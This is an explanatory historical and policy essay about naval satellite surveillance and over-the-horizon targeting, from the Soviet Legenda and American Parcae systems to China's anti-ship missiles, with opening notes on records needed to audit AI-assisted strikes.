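| Casualty assessments, including rejected claims | Harm per strike, measured in the same way throughout | Withheld by Africa Command since 2025; second Barisha review unreleased |
| Rules of engagement by date and place | How much of a change in harm came from looser rules | Partly known through reporting |
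| The full Minab report and the history of the target's file | Who or what put the school on the list | Unreleased in mid-October 2026 |

The log of strikes matters most, because without it researchers can't form a comparison group. In Iran, where Maven supported almost every strike, they would have to compare strikes that used it in different ways. For example, they could check whether strikes on targets that software proposed killed more civilians than strikes on targets that planners chose in advance and Maven only helped schedule. Records of refused proposals are almost as valuable, because researchers could use them to check whether officers refused the right ones.

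Armies have good reason to keep some of this secret because an enemy could use a particular sensor's error rates to hide from it. They could still give the full records to independent reviewers with security clearance and publish totals by campaign and type of target. Hudson also wants a mandatory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm, which would let investigators secure the data before another software update changes the system. Some records of older strikes may never have existed, but the software that writes the fire order could attach its version number and a list of its sources to each new order with very little extra work.

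## How did navies use satellites to aim beyond the horizon?

Navies built sensing-to-targeting pipelines decades before adding AI to them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and the United States each began to link satellites, shore stations, ships and missiles, because anti-ship missiles could fly much farther than a ship's own radar could reach. In *Outlaw Shark*, the retired American admiral Jerry Holland puts the sensor horizon of a major warship at 30 nautical miles (about 56 kilometres) and that of a submarine at 10. The anti-ship version of the American Tomahawk missile had a range of more than 300 nautical miles. A taller mast helps little, since the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height.

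Over-the-horizon targeting means aiming a weapon at something that the firing ship or aircraft cannot detect. Naval gunners did this in the Second World War with the help of an officer ashore, who radioed the target's grid reference, watched where the shells fell and corrected the aim. A missile fired at a distant ship has no such observer, and its target is moving. Holland lists five things the attacker has to do before the target gets away: know the firing ship's position, watch a large area of sea, pick out the target from other ships, send its position to the firing ship, and turn that position into orders for the weapon.

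### Where is the target by now?

If a satellite locates a ship that can make 30 knots but its course is unknown, the ship may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of the reported position half an hour later. This circle is called the area of uncertainty. Its radius is the ship's top speed *v* multiplied by the elapsed time *t*, so its area is π(*vt*)², or about 707 square nautical miles after half an hour. After two hours, which is four times the delay, the radius is 60 nautical miles and the area is 16 times as large, about 11,310 square nautical miles.

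The table adds two invented assumptions: that there is one other ship for every 1,000 square miles of sea, and that the missile's seeker, the radar in its nose, covers a strip 20 miles wide.

| Age of the report | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) | Other ships in the area | Shortest flight to search it all (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 314 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 0.7 | 35 |
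| 2 hours | 60 | 11,310 | 11 | 565 |
| 10 hours | 300 | 282,743 | 283 | 14,137 |

A missile that attacks the first ship its seeker detects has a fair chance of hitting the right one if the report it relies on is half an hour old. If the report is two hours old, the missile would run out of fuel before it had searched the whole area, and would probably find a merchant ship first. A seeker with a wider view doesn't solve this, because it also detects more of the wrong ships. Navies therefore have to consider the seeker together with identification and time late (the delay between the sensor's observation and the weapon's use of it).

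The missile's flight adds to the delay. The U.S. Naval Institute gives the Tomahawk's speed as Mach 0.75, or roughly 500 knots near the sea surface, so a 300-mile flight takes about 36 minutes. If the report was 20 minutes old at launch, the target has had 56 minutes to move when the missile arrives, and the area of uncertainty is about 2,460 square miles. Even with an instant report, the area would be about 1,020 square miles. Harpoon, an earlier American missile with a range of about 60 miles, largely avoided this problem because its target could move only three or four miles during the flight.

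Knowing the target's course and speed helps far more than a slightly shorter delivery time. After one hour, a ship that can make 30 knots in any direction may be anywhere within 2,827 square miles. If observers know its course to within 10 degrees either way and its speed to between 24 and 30 knots, the area shrinks to about 57 square miles, provided the ship doesn't turn. Both navies therefore wanted tracks, not just isolated sightings.

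### Legenda

The Soviet navy needed to find American aircraft carriers to attack them with missiles from bombers and submarines. It had planned to get a rough position from shore stations that picked up the carriers' long-range radio, then send scout bombers to refine it. According to Naval Gazing's *Military Spaceflight Part 4*, an enthusiast's history, this worked less well once the Americans cut back on long-range radio. The Soviets responded with Legenda, a system with two kinds of satellite. US-A satellites, which Western navies called RORSAT, searched the sea with radar, and US-P satellites, which they called EORSAT, detected signals from ships' own radars.

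A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the target. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up would receive an echo 256 times weaker than one at 250 kilometres, all else being equal, so the US-A satellites flew at about 250. At that height the thin upper atmosphere slows a satellite, and solar panels large enough to power the radar would have added enough drag to bring it down quickly. The panels would also have produced no power on the night side of the Earth. The designers instead used a small nuclear reactor that supplied about two kilowatts of electricity. At the end of a mission, originally planned to last 45 days, a rocket was supposed to lift the reactor core to about 900 kilometres, where it would stay for centuries.

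On 24 January 1978 one of these satellites, Kosmos 954, fell on northern Canada with its reactor aboard. The Soviet Union stopped launching radar satellites until 1980 and used pairs of US-P satellites in the meantime. It stopped again until 1984 after a second radar satellite failed and its reactor core came down over the South Atlantic in February 1983. The last US-A satellite flew in 1988. Published counts of the radar satellites range from 32 to 38, partly because the longer lists include test models, a failed launch and two satellites with a different reactor. Counts of the US-P satellites are usually 36 or 37.

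The satellites' orbits determined how recent the information could be. Naval Gazing describes two radar satellites that followed the same path 20 to 30 minutes apart. A ship at 30 knots travels about 12 miles in 25 minutes, so two sightings gave a usable course, and a one-mile error in either position would shift that course by about five degrees. The satellites could often observe the area again on the next orbit, 90 minutes later. After that, they might not observe it for about ten hours, long enough for the area of uncertainty to grow to the size in the table's last row.

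Radar could locate a ship but gave little indication of its type. American analysts put the radar's resolution at 100 to 150 metres, about the length of a destroyer. Rain weakened the signal, heavy seas could hide anything smaller than a carrier, and a ship could reduce its echo by turning its bow or stern towards the satellite. Soviet analysts could make educated guesses from formation, since carriers seldom sail alone and merchant ships usually do. They relied on US-P satellites, which could recognise a carrier's radars, to tell which ship in a group was the carrier. The US Navy tried to prevent this by fitting the same air-search radar, the SPS-49, to almost every warship.

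Reports could go through a command post ashore or directly to ships and submarines with the right antenna, though a submarine had to come near the surface to use it. The weapon in this system was the P-700 Granit missile, which NATO called the SS-N-19 or Shipwreck. The Space Review's *Shipkillers* notes that the nuclear-powered cruiser Kirov, which reached the Soviet Northern Fleet in October 1980, carried 20 of them. Granit was supersonic, which also gave its target less time to move. At 2.5 times the speed of sound, a commonly published figure for high-altitude flight, it would cover 300 miles in about 13 minutes. A 30-knot carrier would move six or seven miles in that time, compared with 18 during a Tomahawk's flight over the same distance.

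Legenda's successor, Liana, also combines radar with signal interception. Its users are almost certainly the Russian navy and military intelligence, according to Hendrickx in *The status of Russia's signals intelligence satellites*. Liana's Pion satellite, first launched in June 2021, carries both a radar and signal receivers, so one spacecraft can locate a ship and help identify it.

### From POPPY to Parcae

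The United States chose signal interception alone. Its navy had designed the POPPY satellites to locate radars on land. In 1967 a new Soviet helicopter carrier, the Moskva, began sea trials with a radar that no other ship had. The Space Review's *Pinning the tail on the Moskva* explains that American analysts could therefore match the intercepted signals to the Moskva, which showed that satellites could track ships.

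The POPPY satellites belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. In October 1970 its director told the secretary of the navy that he had asked his staff to plan an expansion of POPPY's ground stations, according to NRO's *Augmentation of POPPY Facilities for Ocean Surveillance* (1970). *U.S. Navy/NRO Program C Electronic Intelligence Satellites (1958-1977)*, a declassified history on the public archive site The Black Vault, calls the upgraded POPPY an interim system and records a 1972 decision to develop its technology further.

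A test in spring 1971 suggests that satellites were still far from being able to support aiming beyond the horizon. In Project Tangible, two other intercept satellites flew over an American naval exercise off San Diego. Reports arrived an average of two hours and five minutes after observation, by which time a 30-knot ship could be anywhere within an area of about 12,300 square miles. Staff matched 122 of the 158 reports to known ships. The other 36 might have been errors or real ships that nobody had plotted, since staff had position records for only 20 of the 40 ships taking part. The navy had also not logged when each radar was on, so the evaluators could not tell whether the satellites had missed a radar or it had been switched off. With only about two observations a day, they could not follow individual ships from one day to the next.

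The purpose-built replacement was Parcae, whose unclassified name was White Cloud. The first three satellites went up together on 30 April 1976, and a full system had three groups of three. The Space Review's *Fate is in the stars* describes each group as a triangle with sides of 30 to 240 kilometres, orbiting about 1,100 kilometres above the Earth. The NRO did not acknowledge the program until 2023.

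Each satellite recorded when a ship's radar pulse arrived. If the pulse reached satellite A one microsecond before satellite B, the ship was 300 metres closer to A, because radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond. The points on the sea with that difference form a curve. Satellites A and C give a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The method needs extremely accurate clocks. With satellites 100 kilometres apart and a ship 2,000 kilometres away, a timing error of one microsecond moves the calculated position by about 6 kilometres, even when the geometry is favourable.

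Analysts identified ships by their radar signals. Important naval radars were largely hand-built, and small differences between them worked as fingerprints. American ships, submarines and aircraft with special receivers collected these fingerprints at close range, and analysts matched each one to a specific ship. A combination of radars at the same position could also reveal a ship's class. Parcae could not detect a ship that had switched off its transmitters.

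Coverage also depended on where the ground stations were. The satellites sent what they collected to stations around the world, and the National Security Agency processed and reported it (NRO, 2023). Most stations were in the northern hemisphere, and the early satellites apparently could not store signals to transmit later. As a result, Parcae was little use for following Argentine warships in the Falklands War of 1982.

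At first the satellites supplied more data than staff could handle. Staff marked the positions of possibly hostile ships on charts in pencil. According to The Space Review, Ed Mashman, an engineer on the program, recalled that much of the data "just went into the burn bag", the sack for secret waste paper.

### Outlaw Shark

In 1972 the US Navy tried to send satellite intelligence to an aircraft carrier in a project called Outlaw Hawk. Hess and Holland report in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that processing took too long, the data formats didn't match, and some messages never arrived. Others reached the ship but stayed in a locked intelligence compartment because the officers who needed them lacked the clearance. By the time the information got through, it was useful only for analysis after the exercise. Hess had represented the navy in setting requirements for such satellites, so he had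 no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

Outlaw Shark, later in the decade, put a computer at each end of the link. A terminal at the submarine command centre in Naples took intelligence already being sent to a carrier, condensed it and sent it to a submarine. The submarine's computer compared the reports with the boat's own position and contacts, and prepared a search pattern for a missile. In the best case the data arrived six minutes after detection, by which time a 30-knot target could have moved three miles. The crew then entered the target's position and course into the fire control system by hand.

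The software's main job was to turn scattered reports from satellites, patrol aircraft, shore radio stations and underwater listening arrays into tracks. It did this by comparing positions, expected movements and measured features of the signal. Crews could then manage a volume of data that had overwhelmed people plotting by hand.

To let crews without special clearance use the reports, the designers put them all into the format of the Navy Tactical Data System, which ships already used to exchange tracks, and left out any label identifying the source. Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, said the most important decision in making the system work was to give the data to the tactical community instead of the intelligence community. But without the label, crews could not tell from the reports alone whether they were counting one sighting twice.

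Trials at sea began in 1977 on the cruiser USS Josephus Daniels. Hess and Holland report that in exercises over the following years, delivery typically took 20 minutes or more, compared with six minutes at best, and updates came once or at most twice an hour. In half an hour, the area where a fast ship might be grows to a radius of 15 miles. If two such ships are less than 30 miles apart, their areas overlap, and a new report from the overlap could belong to either ship. The sensors also missed some of the neutral ships near the target.

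As delivery became faster, the navy also began sending satellite data directly to ships. The Navy Department Library's *From the Sea to the Stars* (2010), the navy's official space history, describes an October 1984 test that delivered satellite-derived positions to the destroyer USS Spruance in less than ten minutes. The Center for Naval Analyses, an outside reviewer, assessed the test. The navy later broadcast the data directly to the fleet. Each ship had a receiver, called Tactical Receive Equipment, whose users chose the area, types of contact and minimum accuracy they wanted. The receiver discarded everything else. At some point, the navy set a two-minute limit between observation and report.

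Intelligence officers disliked sending sensitive reports to ships before an expert had assessed them. In 1987, the battle group commander aboard the carrier USS Enterprise overruled his intelligence staff and had the receiver connected to the combat information centre. The receiver's only display there was a printer, so someone still had to plot the contacts or type them into another computer.

Hess and Holland write that improved satellites in the second half of the 1980s cut the delay to seconds and reported all surface ships, including friendly and neutral ones. If those satellites detected ships only by their signals, "all" must mean all ships that were transmitting. Most details remain classified.

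### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy developed the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the 1970s so that American ships could strike Soviet ones before coming within range of their missiles. Locke increased its planned range from 140 miles to over 300 because Soviet anti-ship missiles could fly 250 miles. At that range, the missile had to search for its target. In 1975 engineers at Johns Hopkins University designed search patterns for it. Locke's model for these was the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway.

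In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 miles towards the target area and then another 173 in a search pattern before it found a target 240 miles from the launch point. Holland notes that it had no link to a controller during the flight. The test showed that the missile could find a ship without precise coordinates, but not that it could pick the right ship from several, which was harder.

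According to the Navy Department Library, the missile could home accurately on any ship in its field of view, but nobody had worked out how the crew would know where the target was or whether other ships, which the navy called "background" shipping, were near it. A tanker missing from the display could divert the missile and be hit instead of the target, so the attacker needed to know about neutral ships almost as much as about the enemy. This was a new demand on an intelligence system whose charter covered hostile and possibly hostile ships. Some early tracking software assumed that every contact was hostile or might be, so programmers later gave non-hostile contacts arbitrary identification labels to make the software accept them.

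In 1976 Congress gave the navy a year to present a plan for solving the targeting problem or lose the missile. Many naval leaders had avoided asking for satellites to do it because they feared the navy would have to pay for them. Aviators also thought satellites might lead Congress to question the need for patrol aircraft, and officers responsible for ships and weapons worried about the cost of a large command system. The plan the navy submitted in October 1977 combined several sensors, track-matching software like Outlaw Shark's, and a new radar satellite called Clipper Bow.

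Clipper Bow was a radar satellite meant to show the background ships that signal interception missed. A Pentagon committee had rejected an earlier radar satellite in 1969 because radar could not distinguish a warship from an oil tanker. The Soviet Union later dealt with that weakness by pairing radar with interception in its Legenda system. Clipper Bow ended in 1979 because $600 million seemed too high a price for a satellite that helped only against surface ships when Soviet bombers were a growing threat. The United States was left with only interception satellites, so its missile crews had to find silent ships by other means.

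The navy also worried about depending on satellites that others controlled. In a crisis, Washington might point them at the main theatre and leave ships elsewhere without support. So the navy insisted that any system it relied on cover every sea where it operated, without needing a request.

The anti-ship Tomahawk was ready for service in March 1983, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, but the direct connection between the satellite receiver and the missile's control system did not pass its tests until 1989. Soon afterwards, a destroyer squadron commander fired the first live missile using this connection in a fleet exercise, and ships carried the connected system in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 the navy replaced the anti-ship missiles on its deployed ships and submarines with the land-attack version, partly because the Soviet fleet had almost disappeared.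 The U.S. Naval Institute also cites the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away.

### Where people joined the links

Both systems covered most of the kill chain, but neither was fully automatic. The last column describes American practice, about which much more is public.

| Step | Legenda | American system | What American staff and crews did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | US-A detects an echo, or US-P a ship's radar | Parcae detects a ship's radar; aircraft and listening arrays add contacts | Ran the ground stations; at first plotted positions in pencil |
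| Fix | US-A gives the position, and US-P helps identify the ship | Arrival times give the position, and the radar's fingerprint the ship | Matched fingerprints to hulls and compared sources |
| Track | A second satellite, 20 to 30 minutes behind, gives course and speed | Software joins successive reports into tracks | Checked doubtful matches against the ship's own sensors |
| Target | Commanders choose a ship and allot missiles | Commanders choose a ship; software helps plan the search pattern | Judged whether neutral ships were too close |
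| Engage | Granit flies out and its seeker takes over | Tomahawk flies out, searches and homes | Typed in the target data until the late 1980s, and gave the order to fire |
| Assess | Later satellite passes or other reconnaissance | Later intercepts or other reconnaissance | Judged whether a silent ship had sunk or had switched off its radar |

In the late 1970s, an American report on its way to a submarine passed through a ground station, a shore centre where analysts combined it with other sources, and a second shore terminal that selected what that submarine needed. The submarine's crew then compared it with their own contacts and typed it in. Each stop took time and gave someone a chance to question the identification. By 1990, a report could go from satellite to missile control system without passing through an analyst. The shore centres still received the data, but at the same time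 as the ship rather than before it.

The Soviet links needed human judgement at a different point. Radar positions and intercepted signals came from separate satellites that might pass over at different times, so staff or software had to decide whether a radar echo and an intercepted signal belonged to the same ship. If the ships had moved or changed formation between passes, they could match one ship's position with another's identity, even if each was correct on its own.

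Before launching a Tomahawk, an American captain approved a target, an area and a search pattern. After launch, nobody could recall the missile or redirect it to another ship. About half an hour later, its seeker selected whichever ship in that area met its criteria.

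## What did analysts conclude about satellite-guided fleets, and were they right?

The Soviet Union never fired a missile at an American carrier, so no battle showed whether Legenda, its ocean-surveillance satellite system, could have guided one. Analysts relied on exercises, intelligence reports and, after the Soviet collapse, the recollections of Soviet officers. They disagreed over whether the satellites could find a fleet that was hiding, whether the United States should shoot them down, and whether a war between such fleets would turn nuclear. Analysts are debating all three questions again now that China has anti-ship missiles.

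### Could Legenda find a fleet that was hiding?

American intelligence did not rate the radar satellites highly at first. A study commissioned in the summer of 1975 credited them with a "limited capability" to locate some ships, according to The Space Review. A year later, officials under President Gerald Ford concluded that Soviet satellites had improved enough to justify building a weapon against them. The two judgements are compatible. A satellite that finds some ships some of the time is a poor basis for planning an attack, but it still threatens a fleet because the commander can't know which pass will find his ships.

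Soviet naval airmen also placed "no great trust" in satellites or intercepted radio, Maksim Tokarev writes in *Kamikazes* (2014). In the early 1980s they planned to send about 100 bombers, 70 to 80 of them carrying missiles, against the ships around a single carrier. The most common version of their Kh-22 missile flew about 400 kilometres and had to pick up the target with its own radar before the bomber released it. A satellite report could bring the bombers to the right part of the ocean, but their crews still had to find the carrier. They preferred positions from reconnaissance aircraft, then from a destroyer or frigate that shadowed the carrier within sight.

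In another passage, which the Lowy Institute quotes, Tokarev calls the shadowing ship the most reliable source. The airmen may have preferred aircraft anyway because aircraft reports came through their own chain of command. A shadowing ship was also unlikely to survive the first minutes of a war.

Tokarev's account is good evidence of what bomber crews expected to rely on, but weaker evidence of what the satellites could do. The crews had trained in air force colleges, many hoped for air force careers, and the admirals had little faith in them. Radio contact between bombers and cruisers often failed because someone had the wrong frequency or call sign. These airmen might have distrusted the fleet's data even if it was good. Tokarev was a communications officer, not a pilot, and draws partly on a general's recollections. His account also leaves out the missile submarines, which had no scout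 aircraft of their own and so had more reason to use Legenda.

The US Navy was already practising how to hide its ships before there were satellites. Angevine's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes experiments in the Mediterranean in 1956 and 1957, based on an idea from the analyst Ralph Beatty and Jeremiah Denton, a lieutenant who had spent years watching radar screens. A carrier normally sailed inside a ring of escorts, which any radar operator would recognise. Denton and Beatty wanted the ships to spread out among merchant traffic and keep their radars and radios off as much as possible, while other ships acted as decoys.

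In an exercise in March 1957, only one of eight strikes correctly identified a carrier. In the three main exercises, all but one of the carriers lasted at least eight hours, although planners had expected carriers in the Mediterranean to survive for less than two hours in a nuclear war. Carriers were still vulnerable because they have to operate aircraft. In April 1957 USS Lake Champlain used a radio beacon to guide its planes at night, and the attackers located it shortly after the exercise began.

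In a later series, UPTIDE, the navy tested similar methods against submarines that simulated missile attacks. It first measured how a carrier fared with its usual tactics, then tried dispersal, silence and devices that imitated a carrier's noise.

| | Usual tactics, early 1969 | Hiding tactics, 1969 to 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of exercise | 144 | nearly 650 |
| Simulated attacks with missiles | 19 | 14 |
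| Missiles fired | 78 | 56 |
| Missiles aimed well enough to find the carrier | 87% | less than a third |
| Average time the carrier survived | 9 hours | almost 5½ days |

The submarines fired at most about a sixteenth as many well-aimed missiles per hour at a carrier that was hiding as at one using the usual tactics. Ships and crews changed between the two phases, so the tactics may not explain all of the difference. The end of the last exercise in the table gives a better comparison because the same ship used both tactics. USS Ticonderoga escaped detection for 140 hours, then went back to the usual tactics, and the submarines targeted it within four and a half hours.

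Neither series tested hiding from satellites, and the opposing crews were American. One incident suggests how a satellite might have helped the searchers. After days of unsuccessful searching, the submarine USS Sculpin used "strategic information" from outside the exercise area to fire eight simulated missiles from 200 miles away, and two of them might have found the carrier. Hiding also slowed the fleet's own communications. In a 1971 exercise, urgent messages took between ten minutes and more than five hours to arrive.

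In *Maritime Deception and Concealment*, Solomon (2013) extends the argument to Legenda and the other Soviet sensors. He writes that American silence and decoys forced Soviet commanders to depend on scouts within visual range to identify a target. Tokarev's account agrees, and Solomon later noted that many of its details were new in English. Agreement between accounts from opposite sides strengthens the claim, but neither account rests on Soviet records of how often the satellites found a carrier.

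Deception also wastes the attacker's missiles. Suppose 75 bombers carry one missile each, the load that experienced Soviet crews preferred, and each missile has a one-in-ten chance of hitting. The attack would average 7.5 hits. If the crews can't tell the carrier group from three decoy groups and divide their missiles equally, the carrier takes about two hits, and the missiles fired at decoys can't be used later in the war. A commander in that position may hold fire, which Solomon counts as a success for the defender.

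The cautious 1975 estimate has therefore proved more accurate than later fears that the satellites could aim missiles by themselves. It is most accurate for a fleet in the open ocean. Solomon thinks that in a confined sea, even a well-disciplined force might avoid detection for only hours.

### Should the satellites be a target?

A fleet that couldn't count on hiding from satellites could destroy them instead. From the mid-1960s to 1972 the United States had Program 437, an anti-satellite rocket with a 1.4-megaton nuclear warhead, but it then had no replacement. In a memo summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, gave three reasons for this: the Soviet Union had stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapon, an American one would have violated at least the spirit of arms control agreements, and the United States relied more on intelligence from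 space and so "would have more to lose". Then the Soviet tests resumed. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Space Ace*, a government panel urgently recommended a non-nuclear weapon in 1976.

The Space Review reports from declassified papers that the new weapon was meant to destroy ocean-surveillance satellites, rather than to deter the Soviet Union from using its own weapon. In a crisis, destroying those satellites would be most useful before the enemy's missile force had used them to find targets and fire, whereas a deterrent succeeds if nobody uses it.

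Paul Stares had covered the same decision in *The Militarization of Space* (1985), using interviews with former officials. He put more weight on arms control and the vulnerability of American satellites than the papers do. The officials may have remembered the arguments they found most respectable, or the decision may have had several motives.

The result was a small missile that an F-15 fighter launched in a steep climb. The Space Review's *Smashing RORSATs* traces the missile's origins to the Soviet ocean satellites. It carried no explosive and destroyed its target by collision. In a November 1984 test, the homing device aimed at a star, and the Air Force called the result a partial success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can*. According to 19FortyFive, the missile destroyed an old American satellite 345 miles up on 13 September 1985. Soviet radar satellites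 flew at less than half that height.

American naval satellites were also vulnerable. The Soviet interceptor had reached 550 nautical miles (about 1,020 kilometres), and Parcae, the American signal-interception system, orbited only slightly higher, at about 1,100 kilometres. According to the 1975 study, the interceptor could probably go several times higher than it had so far.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), written for Congress, compared possible rules, including a comprehensive ban, a testing ban, a limit of one weapon type per side and "rules of the road" for space. All of them involved a trade-off, because protecting American satellites would also protect the Soviet ones that helped aim missiles at American ships.

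Ashton Carter, a physicist on the report's advisory panel who later became defense secretary, wrote *Satellites and Anti-Satellites* to explain the orbits and weapons to non-technical readers. He distinguished satellites that made both sides safer, such as those that warned of missile launches, from satellites that directly helped one side to attack. He argued that a ban would encourage more of the second type until one side was tempted to break it. Stares took a different view in *Space and National Security* (1987). He thought the navy could reduce the threat with silence, decoys and jamming, and that the United States would lose more than it gained from a contest in shooting down satellites.

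Events did not settle the argument, because the last Soviet radar satellite flew in 1988 and Congress ended the F-15 program the same year. Scowcroft's point about dependence has held up, since American forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and communications as well as intelligence. Carter's warning also looks sound, because countries have since launched many more satellites that can help aim weapons. But shooting them down has become less practical. The Air Force planned to buy just over a hundred of the F-15 missiles, which would have been ample against a handful of Soviet satellites but not against the hundreds that China now has.

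### Would a war at sea turn nuclear?

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s and in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces without anyone intending it. American submarines that went north to sink Soviet attack submarines would also meet Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Aircraft that bombed radars to clear a path would damage the network that warned Moscow of a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders would see their deterrent shrinking and their information getting worse, and could not be sure the losses were accidental. They might then use nuclear weapons while they still could.

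Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in *Nuclear War at Sea* (1985) that nuclear use was more likely to begin at sea than on land. A nuclear weapon used against a ship would kill few or no civilians. Many ships carried both nuclear and conventional weapons, so an opponent could not tell which kind was coming. American naval nuclear weapons also lacked the electronic locks fitted to many weapons on land, so a captain could physically launch them without a code from Washington. Ball also worried that nuclear and conventional forces shared command and communication systems, so an attack meant to disrupt one force would also disrupt the other.

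Linton Brooks, a US naval officer who defended his service's strategy in 1986, replied that Soviet planners already expected to lose missile submarines in a conventional war. He doubted that they would respond with a nuclear strike that could only make their position worse. Posen's argument requires only that Soviet leaders fear waiting would be even worse than escalating. Neither man could cite a real case, because the US and Soviet navies never fought each other.

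Fragile sensors also create pressure to shoot first. Solomon observes that an attacker has its greatest advantage at the start, before the defender has jammed, deceived or destroyed the attacker's sensors. Suppose a commander puts the probability of an imminent enemy attack at *q*. Let *L* be the extra loss from taking the first blow instead of giving it, and *C* the loss from starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Striking first is the better choice if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or when *q* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *C* is nine times *L*, the commander should be more than 90 per cent sure before striking. If a first blow would leave the fleet nearly blind, tripling *L*, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. In this model, fragile sensors make a mistaken first strike more likely, although the commander still needs strong evidence of an attack.

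The US Sixth Fleet faced this choice during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. President Nixon's orders kept it close to the fighting in the eastern Mediterranean, where it had little room to hide, and Soviet ships shadowed its most valuable vessels and reported their positions. Solomon points out that on warning of an attack, the American commander could have fired first and begun a war between the superpowers, or waited and risked his ships. Neither side fired, so it was possible to resist the pressure to shoot first, but we can't tell from one crisis how often commanders would do so.

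Several scholars have applied these arguments to newer forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that American satellites built to warn of nuclear attack would also help defend ships against conventional missiles. China would therefore have a reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war, and Washington might read that as preparation for a nuclear one. China's forces pose a similar problem. Its DF-26 missile has an anti-ship version and can also carry a nuclear warhead, so an American strike on DF-26 launchers to protect a carrier could destroy part of China's nuclear force.

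James Johnson's *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022) extends Posen's argument to AI. Johnson worries that software will shorten the time for decisions and give leaders false or manipulated information during a crisis. A network that combines many sensors to find ships may also help find mobile nuclear launchers, and the side being watched can't inspect the software to learn which it is meant to find.

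Caitlin Talmadge, who had warned in 2017 of nuclear escalation in a war with China, concluded in a 2019 study of Cold War cases that new weapons seldom drive escalation by themselves and more often make possible what leaders already want to do. Better sensors could also have a calming effect. In the model above, a commander who can see that the enemy's missiles are still in their garages will assign a low *q*, whatever the value of *L*. That benefit depends on the commander believing the picture, and a commander facing an opponent who practises deception has good reason to doubt it.

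Concealment has mixed effects on stability. An enemy gains nothing by striking first at a carrier it cannot find, but the carrier's disappearance in a crisis can look like the start of an attack. Solomon thinks American exercises in the early 1980s were partly meant to accustom Soviet observers to such disappearances. He also suggests that a fleet could shoot down unmanned scouts in a crisis with less risk than manned ones, since past shootdowns of unmanned scouts brought little more than diplomatic protests. Having that option might ease the pressure on a commander in the position of the Sixth Fleet's in 1973, but it would also let each side begin to blind the other before a war had started.

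### China's missiles and the missing links

In the 2000s China developed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit a moving ship about 1,500 kilometres away. Andrew Erickson and David Yang (2009) surveyed Chinese technical and military writing and found serious interest in using such missiles to keep American carriers at a distance, and open discussion of how hard the carriers would be to find. In the same issue of the *Naval War College Review*, Eric Hagt and Matthew Durnin examined what they called the missing links. China had a missile in development, some satellites and long-range radars on its coast, but it did not yet have enough satellites to follow a carrier continuously, or a proven way to combine reports from its sensors and pass them to a missile unit in time.

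The analysts' diagnosis was sound, and American officials soon had to assess the missile separately from the system around it. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said that the DF-21D had reached an initial operational capability. China had not yet publicly shown that it could hit a ship at sea. In August 2020 it fired anti-ship ballistic missiles into the South China Sea, and a retired Chinese colonel later claimed that they had hit a moving vessel. Even if they did, hitting a ship in a test is easier than in a war, because the test crew knows roughly where the target is and the target doesn't try to deceive them.

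Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich (2016) argued that physics would limit the threat even after China had filled the gaps. They expected each side in a long war to destroy or disable the other's satellites, leaving China with radars on aircraft and on land. A radar at a height of *h* metres can detect a ship out to about 4.1√*h* kilometres, before allowing for the height of the ship. That gives about 390 kilometres for an aircraft at 9,000 metres and 580 for one at 20,000. Flying far out to sea would extend this reach but expose the aircraft to American fighters. Biddle and Oelrich therefore thought China could close the sea to surface ships only within roughly 400 to 600 kilometres of land it controlled, far less than its missiles' range. Erickson and other critics replied in 2017 that the two had underestimated China's capabilities.

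The number of satellites has since grown greatly. General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, told a congressional commission in April 2025 that China had more than 470 surveillance satellites supporting its weapons. A Space Force fact sheet later that year put the number above 510, including satellites with cameras, radars and radio receivers.

Suppose, using invented rates, that each of 510 satellites passes within view of a given carrier twice a day, and that one pass in ten produces a usable sighting because on the others there is cloud or darkness or the satellite is pointed elsewhere. Sightings then come every 14 minutes on average. If a missile launches 14 minutes after a sighting and flies for 12, a 30-knot ship can have moved 13 nautical miles, which leaves an area of uncertainty of about 530 square nautical miles. During Legenda's ten-hour gaps, that area could grow to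 more than 280,000. A falling warhead has only seconds to search even the smaller area, so China would also need the ship's course or a way to update the missile in flight.

China has also placed large imaging satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they can watch the same region continuously. A January 2024 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that one of them, Yaogan-41, could make out details of about 2.5 metres, while an aircraft carrier is more than 300 metres long.

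Nobody could inspect so many images by hand, so automatic detection matters as much as the satellites. The best public demonstration comes from a civilian study. Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to find ships in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, then compared the results with the positions that ships broadcast. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they found did not appear in public tracking data. A ship can therefore no longer hide from satellites by switching off its transmitters. But the study didn't test detection against military decoys, such as radar reflectors that imitate an aircraft carrier, and it used stored images rather than live ones.

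Those developments have made one of Solomon's forecasts out of date. In 2013 he saw nothing in the physics of sensors to suggest that an attacker would soon be able to do without scouts at visual range, but a camera in space can now do part of that work in clear weather. His broader argument about decoys holds up better. A smaller ship that reflects radar and transmits like a carrier might still fool both a radar satellite and a radio receiver, although the defender now has to fool cameras too.

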